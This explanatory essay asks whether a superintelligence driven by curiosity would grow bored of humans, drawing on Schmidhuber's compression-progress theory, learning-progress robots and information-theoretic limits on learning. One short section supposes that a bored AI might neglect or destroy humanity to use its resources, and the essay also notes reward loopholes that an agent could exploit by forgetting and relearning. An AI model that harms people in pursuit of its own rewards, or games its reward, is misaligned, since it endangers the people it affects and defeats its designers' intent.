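# Would a superintelligence driven by curiosity grow bored of humans?

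## The claim that curiosity would protect humans, and the terms needed to test it

Some people hope that a very curious artificial intelligence would preserve humanity because it would find humans interesting. Elon Musk gave the best-known version of this view in July 2023, when he introduced his company xAI. He said that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*).

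The obvious objection is that curiosity about a thing ends once it is understood. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on curious machines since 1990, argued in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that data interest an observer only while the observer is still getting better at predicting them. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, and presumably a fast learner. (This is the older, narrower meaning of the term. Since September 29, 2026, US federal agencies have been under orders to write "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.) If such a system were curious in Schmidhuber's sense, its interest in humans might be intense and brief.

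### Agents, rewards and models

In AI research, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person. A reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, which is higher when things go well by some chosen measure. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods by which an agent adjusts its choices to collect more reward over the long run. Suppose a robot loses a point whenever it hits a wall and gains ten when it reaches its charger. After enough collisions, it will settle on routes that avoid the walls, even though no programmer specified a route.

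Points of this sort are external rewards, since they depend on success at a task that someone set. They have a practical weakness. In a large building the robot may wander for days before it first reaches the charger, and until then it has almost nothing to learn from. Schmidhuber's remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own learning or experience. In the simplest version the total reward at time *t* is the plain sum of the two:

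$$r(t) = r_{\text{ext}}(t) + r_{\text{int}}(t)$$

When the external part of the reward is zero, the agent acts from curiosity alone. Most of what follows concerns this case, because an AI with other rewards might keep humans around for reasons other than curiosity.

The agent usually needs a predictive model to compute an intrinsic reward. This model assigns probabilities to possible next observations, given the past and the action the agent is about to take. Prediction error is the gap between the model's prediction and what the agent then observes. Learning progress is the fall in that error over time. Suppose a robot finds a light switch. At first, its model assigns a 50% chance that pressing the switch will turn on the lamp. After a dozen presses, it assigns a 99% chance. Learning progress was high during those presses and is now close to zero, although the lamp works as well as before.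 A robot rewarded only for learning progress will leave the switch and try something else.

### Prediction as compression

Schmidhuber states his theory in bits. Predicting data and compressing it are the same skill. Suppose that a sender and a receiver share a predictive model, and the sender wants to transmit a sequence of symbols as briefly as possible. The best available codes use about −log₂ *p* bits for a symbol to which the model gave probability *p*. A symbol given a 50% chance takes 1 bit, and one given a 1% chance takes about 6.6 bits. A symbol given a 99% chance takes only about 0.015 bits, because the receiver could already predict it with near certainty. Better predictions therefore make messages shorter. The description length of some data is the total number of bits that an observer needs to encode them with its present model.

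*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the strings 0101010101 and 1001011100. A fair coin is equally likely to produce both, but only the first has an evident pattern. Compression can't shorten a ten-digit string by much, so the comparison below uses a million digits of each kind. It also adds a third string that Schmidhuber discusses, the digits of π, written here in binary to match the others. The figures are rough.

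| A million binary digits | Bits before any learning | Bits once the observer has the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | 1,000,000 | under 1,000 |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 (there is no rule) |
| The digits of π | 1,000,000 | a few thousand |

An observer learns the repeating string's pattern almost at once. The coin flips can't be compressed, because their unpredictability is all irreducible, meaning that no amount of learning removes it. The digits of π also look random, and a learner that only keeps statistics on recent digits predicts the next one no better than chance. But a few lines of code can generate them all. An observer that finds such a program saves nearly a million bits at once, and then has no more to learn from the digits than from the repeating string. Compression progress is the number of bits saved when an observer's model improves, and Schmidhuber proposes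 rewarding the agent in proportion to it.

The equivalence also holds for working systems. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) turned language models into compressors this way. Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%, beating the specialised formats PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%). On random data, the general-purpose compressor gzip saved nothing, and a small network trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the file's size, because confident wrong guesses take many bits to correct. These figures leave out the size of the model itself. With it included, the language models do far worse than standard compressors on files as small as the one gigabyte the researchers used, so some theorists add the length of the model to the description length.

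Whether a string of digits looks random depends partly on the observer. Finzi and colleagues give the example of pseudorandom generators, short programs whose output cryptographers believe no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish from chance without the secret starting number. An observer with that number could predict every digit. The same is true of human behaviour, to a lesser degree. A superintelligence might find rules in behaviour that seems arbitrary to humans. It would then have more to learn from us than we have from each other, but it would also learn faster, so its greater ability does not by itself determine how long the learning would last.

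### Three meanings of "interesting"

The word "interesting" has at least three different meanings in ordinary speech, and the hope that curiosity will protect humans is appealing partly because people confuse them.

A thing can be interesting because it is surprising. Early curious machines worked on this basis and were rewarded for prediction error itself. But some sources stay surprising forever, and a machine can learn nothing from them. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent in front of a screen of white noise, where every frame is new and no frame helps to predict the next. He calls this data boring and compares it with the opposite case, a permanently dark room, where the agent's model also can't improve because it can predict the view perfectly after a moment.

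A thing can also be interesting because it has learnable structure, meaning regularity that the observer does not yet know but could learn. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) survey proposed measures of interest and separate objects that are merely uncommon or hard to predict from objects that would improve the observer's model. They treat interest as a relation between an object and the observer's present state, so the same object may fascinate a novice and bore an expert. They also want the measure to estimate future progress, because an agent has to decide where to spend its effort before it knows what it will learn.

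Finally, people call things interesting when they value them for their own sake. A parent does not tire of a child who has become predictable, and plenty of people reread novels they nearly know by heart. An AI with a lasting preference of this kind for humans would have a reason to keep them however much it learned about them. But the protection would come from that preference rather than from curiosity. The AI's designers would have had to instil a lasting concern for humans, which is the hard problem that relying on curiosity was supposed to avoid.

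Here, curiosity means only an interest in what can still be learned. This is the version that has a worked-out theory and has been built into working machines.

### The saturation argument

A source is saturated, for a given agent, when it yields too little further learning progress to compete with other sources. With that term one can put the objection to Musk's hope as an argument in four steps:

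1. Learning progress drives the AI.
2. What the AI can still learn from people runs down.
3. Other sources, including ones that the AI makes for itself, offer more learning progress for the same cost.
4. So the AI stops attending to people.

Step 1 is an assumption. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote to accompany their book on the dangers of superintelligence, disputes the idea that any sufficiently smart AI would inevitably come to value novelty and variety. Standard language model training doesn't produce curiosity in Schmidhuber's sense either, even though, as Delétang and colleagues note, its objective is a compression objective. Language models learn to compress whatever text their developers give them, while an agent in Schmidhuber's framework also chooses what to look at, as a scientist chooses experiments,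 and is rewarded when the choice leads to improvement. Without that choice, there is no curiosity or boredom in the relevant sense. Critics of Musk's hope still lose little by granting the assumption, because the hope also depends on it, since an AI with no curiosity has no curiosity-based reason to keep humans.

Most people find step 2 counterintuitive because human beings seem inexhaustible. Schmidhuber lists several reasons a source can stop rewarding a curious agent. The agent may already be able to predict it, the source may be unpredictable and show no sign of becoming less so, or it may take more effort to learn than other things. Human unpredictability is therefore not enough to hold the agent's attention. An AI might learn how people generally behave but never be able to predict what a particular woman will say at breakfast. If the remaining uncertainty were irreducible, it would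 give the AI no reward.

Renewal, the new learnable structure that a source creates as it changes, could hold the AI's attention. People keep producing new music, slang, institutions and quarrels. Suppose that humanity contains 1,000 units of learnable structure and adds 1 more each day, while the AI can learn 101 units a day. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The stock falls by 100 units a day and is gone after ten days. From then on the AI gains 1 unit a day for as long as people go on changing, so its reward from people drops by about 99% but doesn't reach zero. How much reward remains depends on how fast humans produce things that are new to the AI, which may be much slower than the rate at which they produce things that are new to each other.

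Whether 1 unit a day is enough depends on the alternatives, so the argument relies heavily on step 3. If the AI can get 5 units elsewhere for the same effort, it will go elsewhere, even though it could still learn from people. If it has nothing left to learn elsewhere, 1 unit a day makes humans the most interesting subject available. Comparing humanity with lifeless planets does not settle this, because a superintelligence could also build things to study. In *Elon Musk*, an interview from February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk why an AI would not be more interested in what it could turn humans into. The answer is open in principle, because worlds that the AI makes for itself might be endlessly instructive, might be noise, or might hold few surprises for the system that designed them.

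If the three premises hold, the conclusion in step 4 follows for any agent that is reasonably good at collecting reward. In this literature, "boredom" means that an agent turns away from a saturated source, and doesn't imply any feeling. The conclusion has two qualifications. First, the agent has to notice that the reward is falling. Schmidhuber observes that a good learning method must detect and forecast the decline, and that traditional reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to do this well, so a clumsy agent might linger over people long after they stopped yielding reward. Second, step 4 in its strict form requires alternatives that are both better and plentiful, because a superintelligence could probably attend to a great many things at once. If each of its other projects also yields less as the AI puts more effort into it, a small share of its attention might stay on humans indefinitely.

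### The missing fifth step

These four steps don't determine what happens to people if the AI stops attending to them. The AI might move its activities elsewhere and leave humans safe on Earth. It might neglect them, which could be harmless or ruinous depending on how much they had come to rely on it. It might also destroy them, without any hostility, because it wanted their land and energy for more rewarding experiments. Predicting which outcome would follow requires a fifth step, with premises about the AI's other goals, the resources it needs and any restraints on how it gets them.

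Even if the four steps fail and the AI stays interested in humans, it may not treat them well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, doubted that people would enjoy living in a world that an AI had optimised to make them as interesting to it as possible. Shin made a similar point when reporting Musk's original remark, citing the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills all but five people and keeps those five alive to torment them.

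## 1990 to 2007: Machines that turn away from what they have learned

In step 4 of the saturation argument, an agent stops attending to a source that no longer teaches it much. Working machines already do this, but the earliest curious machines could get stuck on one source for ever. Researchers adopted learning progress as a reward largely to fix this.

### Machines that seek out their own errors

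Schmidhuber's first curious agent, built in 1990, had two neural networks. A predictor learned to forecast what the agent would sense next from everything it had sensed and done so far. A controller chose the actions and received a curiosity reward proportional to the predictor's errors. The controller therefore learned to seek situations that the predictor forecast badly. This is sensible as long as the predictor then improves, and Schmidhuber (2010) concedes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that the design optimistically assumed it would.

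An agent rewarded for its prediction errors would earn a large reward for every frame of static on a screen, like the one in Schmidhuber's example, and would never have a reason to look away. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) traces the name to a 2018 paper by Yuri Burda and colleagues. In one variant the television is just part of the environment, while in another the agent has the remote control and can produce new noise whenever it likes.

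The trap doesn't require true randomness. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that can't predict how it will bounce when it runs into a wall at speed. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take near-perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. A robot that seeks prediction errors may go on ramming the wall indefinitely, learning nothing and possibly breaking itself.

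### Rewarding improvement instead

In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward from the predictor's errors to its improvements. In one of his two designs, an extra network learned to forecast how much each round of learning would change the predictor's output, and the agent's reward was the size of that expected change. Static sends the predictor wildly varying signals, but they hardly change it in the long run, and the extra network can learn this. The reward for watching static then disappears, as it does wherever the predictor becomes perfect.

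His group's 1995 version measured improvement as information gain, or how much an observation changed the probabilities that the predictor gave to possible next events. In the 1997 version, two modules proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results, so each could win by finding a regularity the other hadn't yet learned.

These agents operated in simple simulated worlds. A physical robot faces an additional difficulty because it does many different things in quick succession. Suppose it predicts badly how objects will slip in its grip but predicts well what it will see when it turns its head. If it compares its latest error with its error a moment earlier, it will register progress every time it switches from gripping to looking, even though it has learned nothing. To measure learning, it has to compare its current errors in gripping with its earlier ones, so it must first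 work out which of its experiences belong together.

### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer and colleagues solved this with an algorithm they called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It works as follows:

1. The robot stores each experience as a record of what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. All records start in a single region. When a region holds more than a set number of records (about 250), the algorithm cuts it in two, choosing the cut that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. The robot thus sorts its own activities, without a programmer telling it that biting and looking are different things.
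3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from that region's records. Whenever the robot acts, the algorithm adds the size of the resulting prediction error to the region's list.
4. The algorithm computes the region's learning progress from that list.
5. The robot considers a sample of possible actions, looks up the region to which each belongs, and takes the action whose region has the highest progress. Some of the time, typically 35%, it acts at random instead.

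In step 4, the learning progress *L* of a region is the fall in its average error:

$$L(t) = \bar{e}(t-\tau) - \bar{e}(t)$$

Here *ē*(*t*) is the mean of roughly the last 25 errors in the region, and *τ* is typically 15. Averaging keeps one lucky or unlucky guess from looking like a trend. Because *t* counts only visits to that region, the robot can leave an activity for hours and resume the comparison where it left off. Without the random actions, the robot would never revisit a region that once looked unpromising.

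A small example shows how attention moves under this rule. A robot can press a light switch it already understands, watch static, roll a ball or drop a piece of cloth. Its prediction error runs from 0 to 100. The error stays at 1 for the switch and at 50 for the static. For the ball it starts at 80 and halves with every session of practice. For the cloth, which folds in complicated ways, it also starts at 80 but falls by only a tenth per session. The robot tries everything once, and after that it picks whichever activity showed the most progress in its latest session. (To keep the arithmetic short, this robot takes no random actions and doesn't average its errors.)

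| After session | Switch | Static | Ball | Cloth | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 8 | Ball |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 8 | Ball |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | Ball |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | Cloth |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.2 | Cloth |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.7 | Ball |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.7 | Cloth |

The numbers are the progress in each activity's latest session. The robot plays with the ball until session 7 and then moves to the cloth. After session 12 it goes back to the ball once, gains only 2.5 points and returns to the cloth. It never goes back to the switch or the static. It leaves the ball with a little still to learn because the cloth now offers more progress. If someone took the cloth away, the robot would have reason to return to the ball.

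After the same first round, a robot that sought the largest error would choose the cloth, where its error is now 72. After four sessions, that error would be down to 47. The static would then have the largest error, at 50, and the robot would watch it indefinitely, with the ball only half learned.

### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried their algorithm on a simulated wheeled robot in a room with a toy that responded to the pitch of the robot's sounds. One range of pitches made the toy jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. Another made it stand still, so that its distance depended on how the robot drove, which was harder to predict. The remaining range made it move at random. After about 250 actions of all kinds, the robot concentrated on the easy sounds and later on the harder ones, largely avoiding the random ones throughout. Across 100 repetitions, it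 learned the harder part about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

The Playground Experiment used a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The dog couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, crouch and bite, and strike with a leg. Its sensors gave three yes-or-no readings: whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It started with no information about how its actions affected these readings.

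In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the dog began by doing everything equally often. Then it stopped biting and bashing and only looked around. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at empty air, and then bashed just as aimlessly. It went back to looking, this time at the area around one of the toys, and then bit the toy that could be bitten, often successfully. That activity faded and returned once more before the dog turned to bashing the right toy. Each activity rose to a peak and then declined. The researchers call such temporary sources of learning "progress niches", and write that they gradually disappear as the robot learns to predict them.

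Each run on the real robot took at least several hours, so after several runs the team built a simulation of the mat from a few thousand recorded actions and ran the experiment 200 more times. The runs varied a good deal, and 34% of them showed the complete sequence, in which looking came first and aimless biting and bashing each came before the well-aimed kind. Although nobody had set the dog either task, it went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy in every run and a period of successful bashing in 78% of them.

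The experiment is good evidence that a reward for learning progress produces boredom, in the sense used here, in a physical machine without its designers scheduling it. It didn't test what happens when a source renews itself. The researchers deliberately let every toy come to rest before the dog's next action, so the toys were the same in the last hour as in the first.

### Learning progress in larger worlds

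For years, learning progress was hard to use with large neural networks and camera images. Hou and colleagues offer a fairly simple method, Learning Progress Monitoring, which uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large an error the *previous* version of the dynamics model would have made in the same situation. The agent's reward is the predicted old error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. When the agent watches static, the error model learns to predict large errors and the dynamics model keeps making them, so the reward averages about zero. It is also near zero for anything the agent already knows. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the researchers prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

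They first compared the method with rivals on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image again, while an image of a 1 led to a random image of another digit. With their method, the reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method designed to estimate the noise and subtract it took about 400 steps, and gave higher rewards for the random images until then. Another, which rewards observations unlike those in its recent memory, gave higher rewards for the random images throughout training.

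The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no external reward. In one version, a wall showed flickering noise. In another, the equivalent of the television with a remote control, the agent could call up a random photograph by choosing to do nothing. The agent using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both noisy versions. Without noise, the agent using the memory-based method visited slightly more.

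A third test shows the trade-off more clearly. The agent drives a small car in a valley, and the researchers measure what share of 100 combinations of position and speed it reaches. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers.

| Method | What it rewards | Reached without noise | Reached with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Fall in prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
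| Ensemble | Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse dynamics features | Prediction error on things the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | Error in imitating a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Without noise, prediction error is a good guide to what remains to be learned, and one of the two methods based on it does better than Learning Progress Monitoring, but noise ruins that method's performance. Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over the ensemble in the last column is less secure, because the researchers ran each method only five times and their own method's results varied by about 15 points. On three Atari games, each with and without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of the six conditions. The best method on ordinary Space Invaders lost its entire score when noise was added.

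The result most relevant to boredom comes from Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player must explore for a long time before scoring anything. The agent's intrinsic reward declined as it exhausted the areas it could reach. Its boredom with those areas ended after about 20 million steps, when it reached a part of the game it had never seen and the reward rose sharply again.

### Do people follow learning progress?

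In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people a choice much like the one in the four-activity example. Participants saw four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In three families the answer followed a rule, which was harder in each family than in the one before, and in the fourth it was random. After 15 compulsory guesses per family, everyone made 250 more on whichever families they chose. The researchers told about half of the participants to learn as much as possible for a test, and gave the rest no goal.

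For more than 70% of the participants in each group, the model that best explained their choices combined how often they were currently guessing right with how much that rate had recently changed. Learning progress therefore influenced people's choices even when nobody had asked them to learn. Of those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out whatever they got wrong. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, reports a similar result from a different task. People tended to stay in an environment while they were learning quickly there, though how new an environment looked also influenced where they went next.

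But people were far from pure progress-seekers. The group preparing for a test chose the random monsters 37% of the time, more than any other family, much like a machine in front of a noisy television. The group without a goal chose the easiest family 33% of the time, though most of them probably had little left to learn from it. Some people evidently enjoy, or at least don't mind, repeating what they can already do. Human experience is therefore a poor guide to how a strict progress-seeker would behave. People who imagine a curious mind that never tires of humanity may be picturing their own mixture of motives.

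### From small machines to a superintelligence

These machines turn away from what they have learned because of how they are rewarded, not because they are small. A faster learner on the same play mat would have finished with the toys sooner. Designers also have a reason to want this behaviour. In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019), agents that valued information less once they had absorbed it learned better models of their surroundings than curious agents without that feature.

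How long a source of learning lasts depends on what the observer can perceive and tries to predict. The AIBO mastered a toy in the sense that it could predict three yes-or-no readings. A child with the same toy would also notice its weight, its taste and the way it wears out. A superintelligence might find much more to learn from the toy, and more still from people. The experiments therefore can't show how long a far more capable agent would take to run out of things to learn about us, or whether it ever would.

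They also leave open how such an agent would respond when people change. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, points out that researchers haven't settled on one formula for learning progress. The choice matters when the thing being studied changes. If someone swapped the ball in the example for an oddly weighted one, the robot's error might jump from 2.5 to 60. The formula in Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity would count that as progress of −57.5, so the robot would avoid the ball just when it had become worth studying again, and only random actions would bring it back. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring the minus sign, as Schmidhuber had done in one of his 1991 designs. The jump would then attract the robot at once. With either formula, the robot has to touch the ball again to find out that it has changed.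 Similarly, an AI that had lost interest in people could miss many of the ways they change if it seldom checked.

A superintelligence would presumably also plan further ahead. Oudeyer and colleagues deliberately designed their robot to consider only the learning progress it expected from its next action. An agent that looked decades ahead might keep studying people through a dull period in their history because it expected to learn more from a later one. Or it might predict that it would soon run out of things to learn from people, and never study them closely.

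All these machines had small worlds to explore, and it is uncertain whether curiosity alone would keep a more capable system exploring. Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews ways intrinsic rewards fail to produce lasting exploration or increasingly complex behaviour. Belikov argues that more capable systems may need several such rewards at once, along with memory, communication and pressures such as limited energy. A superintelligence built this way would have reasons besides learning progress to attend to people or ignore them.

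## 2007 to 2010: Reward for compression progress, and why it shrinks

People are complicated and change over time, unlike the robot dog's toys. Between 2007 and 2010, Schmidhuber generalised his idea of curiosity to cover any source of data, from a light switch to a civilisation. Combined with some results from learning theory, this general version implies two limits on the reward an agent can collect from one source.

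### Store, compress, reward, act

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, set out the theory in terms of compression. In Schmidhuber's fuller version of 2008, the agent does four things:

1. It stores everything that it senses and does. Schmidhuber thinks this is practical. By his estimate, half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of experience at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the rate of a watchable film.
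2. It spends some of its computing time looking for shorter ways to encode this history.
3. Whenever it finds one, it receives an intrinsic reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
4. It chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward over the rest of its life.

The third step needs care, because the history keeps growing. Suppose that the history took 1,000 bits yesterday and that today's observations would add 200 more. An agent that compared yesterday's total with today's might seem to have got worse, even on a day when it learned a lot. Schmidhuber therefore has the agent test its old and new compressors on the same data:

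$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Here *h*(*t*+1) is the history including the latest observation, *p*(*t*) and *p*(*t*+1) are the old and new compressors, and *C* is the number of bits a compressor needs to encode that history. If the old compressor needs 1,200 bits and the new one needs 1,050, the reward is 150.

Testing a compressor on a whole lifetime of data is slow, and it gets slower as the agent ages. Schmidhuber lets the compressor work in the background, so the reward may arrive long after the action that made it possible. He acknowledged in 2010 that the working systems had so far tested themselves on only part of the history, to save time.

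### Interest as a rate of change

The theory separates beauty from interest. The beauty *B* of some data, for a given observer at a given time, is the negative of the number of bits that the observer needs to encode them, so simpler data are more beautiful. Interestingness *I* is the rate at which beauty is increasing:

$$I(D, O(t)) \propto \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}$$

In 2007 Schmidhuber illustrated the difference between compressibility and compression progress by asking which song a listener should play next. A song the listener has just heard ten times in a row takes few bits to encode, but the listener can't reduce that number any further. A song in a completely unfamiliar style takes many bits, and the listener can't find a pattern that would reduce them. The best choice is unfamiliar enough to contain something new but familiar enough for the listener to learn it quickly,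 though it too will eventually become boring.

The dark room and the screen of white noise both have zero interest, because the number of bits needed to encode each never falls. The dark room also distinguishes Schmidhuber's theory from that of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, whose agents act to make their sensations predictable. Schmidhuber's agent would soon get bored and leave the room, but an obvious objection to Friston's view is that his agent ought to shut itself inside.

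Interest can also rise before it falls. Schmidhuber notes that when an agent returns to data it once couldn't compress, the reward may grow for a while, and it declines only when the agent has learned the new regularity. An AI might therefore find people dull at first because it lacks the concepts to understand them, then become much more interested later.

### The limit for a fixed record

Consider first a record that never grows, such as an archive of everything that people wrote before a certain date. Let *L*₀ be the number of bits that the agent needs for the archive at the start, *L*₁ the number after its first improvement, and so on. Each reward is the difference between two neighbouring lengths, so when one adds the rewards up, everything in the middle cancels:

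$$(L_0 - L_1) + (L_1 - L_2) + \dots + (L_{T-1} - L_T) = L_0 - L_T \le L_0 - L_{\min}$$

The agent's rewards form a telescoping sum, so their total can't exceed the archive's initial compressed length minus *L*min, the length of its shortest possible description, which Schmidhuber gives as the limit for any compressor. If the archive takes 1,000 bits at first and its shortest description takes 300, the agent can earn at most 700. A slow learner might earn this as 400, then 200, then 100, while a brilliant one might earn it all at once. Greater intelligence helps an agent get closer to the maximum and get there sooner, but it doesn't raise the maximum.

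Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that a new object may also make an agent's older data easier to compress, as when a discovery about the brain explains a habit recorded in old diaries. For an agent that already knows about brains, the shortest description of the archive may be less than 300 bits. But it can't be less than zero, so the total reward from the archive can't exceed the original 1,000.

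The limit holds only if the agent is penalized for getting worse. Under Schmidhuber's formula, an agent that forgets something worth 100 bits receives a reward of −100, and relearning it only cancels the loss. If the designers rewarded improvements and ignored lapses, the agent could forget and relearn the same archive forever. A reward that drops the minus sign, as in one of Schmidhuber's 1991 designs, has the same flaw. So does testing only on recent data, because the agent can then forget old records without penalty and earn reward for learning them again. These loopholes would prolong an AI's interest in people, but only by letting it earn reward for relearning what it had forgotten.

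An agent also can't be sure when it has compressed data as far as possible, because no general method exists for finding the shortest description of given data. Schmidhuber gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, which greatly compressed the record of falling apples and other objects. More than two centuries later, Einstein's general relativity compressed it further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. An agent that lost interest in gravity in 1800 would have missed this. On average, though, giving up after a long period without a breakthrough may be reasonable. Herrmann and Schmidhuber proved in 2026 that, for an idealised compressor, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one.

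### The limit for an endless stream

People keep producing data, so the agent has more than the existing archive to compress. A stream of observations can continue forever while its underlying rules never change, like the rolls of a loaded die. The total reward then no longer has a fixed ceiling, because every new observation brings bits that the agent may later save.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, analysed how much there is to learn from such a stream. They start from the average number of bits that an ideal learner would need for *n* observations, and split it in two:

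$$S(n) = S_0\, n + S_1(n)$$

*S*₀ is the irreducible unpredictability of each observation, the number of bits that even an observer who already knew the rules would need to encode it. *S*₁(*n*) is the number of extra bits needed because the observer has to learn the rules along the way, so it measures how much learnable structure the first *n* observations have revealed. It also equals the information those observations give about the entire future of the stream.

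For every unchanging source, *S*₁ grows more slowly than *n*, so the average amount learned per observation tends to zero. Bialek and colleagues describe this as a law of diminishing returns.

Finzi and colleagues roughly measure the same thing in a real neural network. They plot the network's error on each new piece of data during training, and take the area between this curve and the final error. By their measures, the structure in a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than its random content, so most of what a curious agent records would never bring it any reward.

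### Three ways for the total to grow

Bialek and colleagues found that *S*₁ can grow in three ways, which they illustrated with simulated chains of a billion spins. A spin is a tiny magnet that points either up or down, so each chain is equivalent to a string of binary digits.

In one chain, each spin tended to line up with its neighbour, and the strength of this tendency never changed. An observer needs only the last spin to predict the next one, so longer stretches reveal nothing more and *S*₁ stays constant. The total is also bounded for a signal that repeats exactly, since an observer who knows the cycle and the current position in it can predict everything.

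In another chain, the researchers drew a new strength at random every 400,000 spins, which gives an observer a number to learn. The observer can estimate the strength more accurately as it sees more spins from the current stretch, but each further digit of accuracy takes many more spins than the last. *S*₁ grows like the logarithm of *n*, so it has no upper limit but rises ever more slowly.

The last chain also had changing strengths, but its distant spins influenced one another, more weakly the further apart they were. A longer stretch reveals fainter and more distant influences, so the observer keeps finding new things to estimate instead of only refining old estimates, and *S*₁ grows as a power of *n*, such as its square root. The same happens when an observer learns a smooth curve without knowing its formula, because more data lets it fill in finer detail.

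Human language may belong to this last class. In the 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed people passages of English and had them guess the next letter. Bialek and colleagues cite a later reanalysis of his data by Wolfgang Hilberg, which found a component that grows roughly as the square root of the passage's length. They also cite a study of long texts such as *Moby-Dick* that found the same. They treat this as a hint rather than a proof. Shannon's readers also already knew English, so his data show how much a reader gains from seeing more of one text, not how long an AI could keep learning from everything people write.

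### A source with a million unknown numbers

The logarithmic case allows an exact prediction of how the reward declines. Suppose that *k* unknown numbers, or parameters, describe the source completely. A bent coin has one, its chance of landing heads. A loaded die has five, because the sixth probability follows from the others. For such a source, Bialek and colleagues derive

$$S_1(n) \approx \frac{k}{2} \ln n$$

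in natural units, or nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The formula leaves out terms that stop growing as *n* increases.

The reward for one more observation follows in three steps.

1. After *n* observations, a good learner's estimate of each parameter is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. The extra cost of encoding an observation depends on the square of that error. For all *k* parameters together it comes to about *k*/(2*n*) nats.
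2. One more observation reduces this extra cost from *k*/(2*n*) to *k*/(2(*n*+1)). The difference, roughly *k*/(2*n*²), is the improvement in predicting the next observation.
3. The same observation lets the agent encode each of the *n* observations in its history slightly more cheaply, also by about *k*/(2*n*²) on average. Multiplying by *n* gives a saving of about *k*/(2*n*) on the whole history.

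Schmidhuber's formula rewards an agent for how much it improves the compression of its whole history, and this reward falls in proportion to 1/*n*. Most of the working machines are rewarded only for predicting the next observation better, and that reward falls much faster, in proportion to 1/*n*². The table gives both rewards for a source with a million parameters.

| Observations so far | Bits saved on the stored history | Improvement on the next observation, in bits |
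|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.0072 | 0.000000000072 |
| 10 billion | 0.000072 | 0.0000000000000072 |

With a hundred times as much data, the reward for saving bits on the history is a hundred times smaller, and the reward for better prediction is ten thousand times smaller. The total saving still grows without limit, because the agent saves another *k*/2 bits, or half a million in this example, every time the number of observations doubles. Between 100 million and 10 billion observations, it saves about 3.3 million bits. To save that much again, it would have to continue to a trillion. A source can therefore contain unlimited learnable structure and still yield less and less per observation.

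The total reward for better prediction, by contrast, is limited even here. It is another telescoping sum, so it can't exceed the gap between the agent's first prediction error and the smallest possible error.

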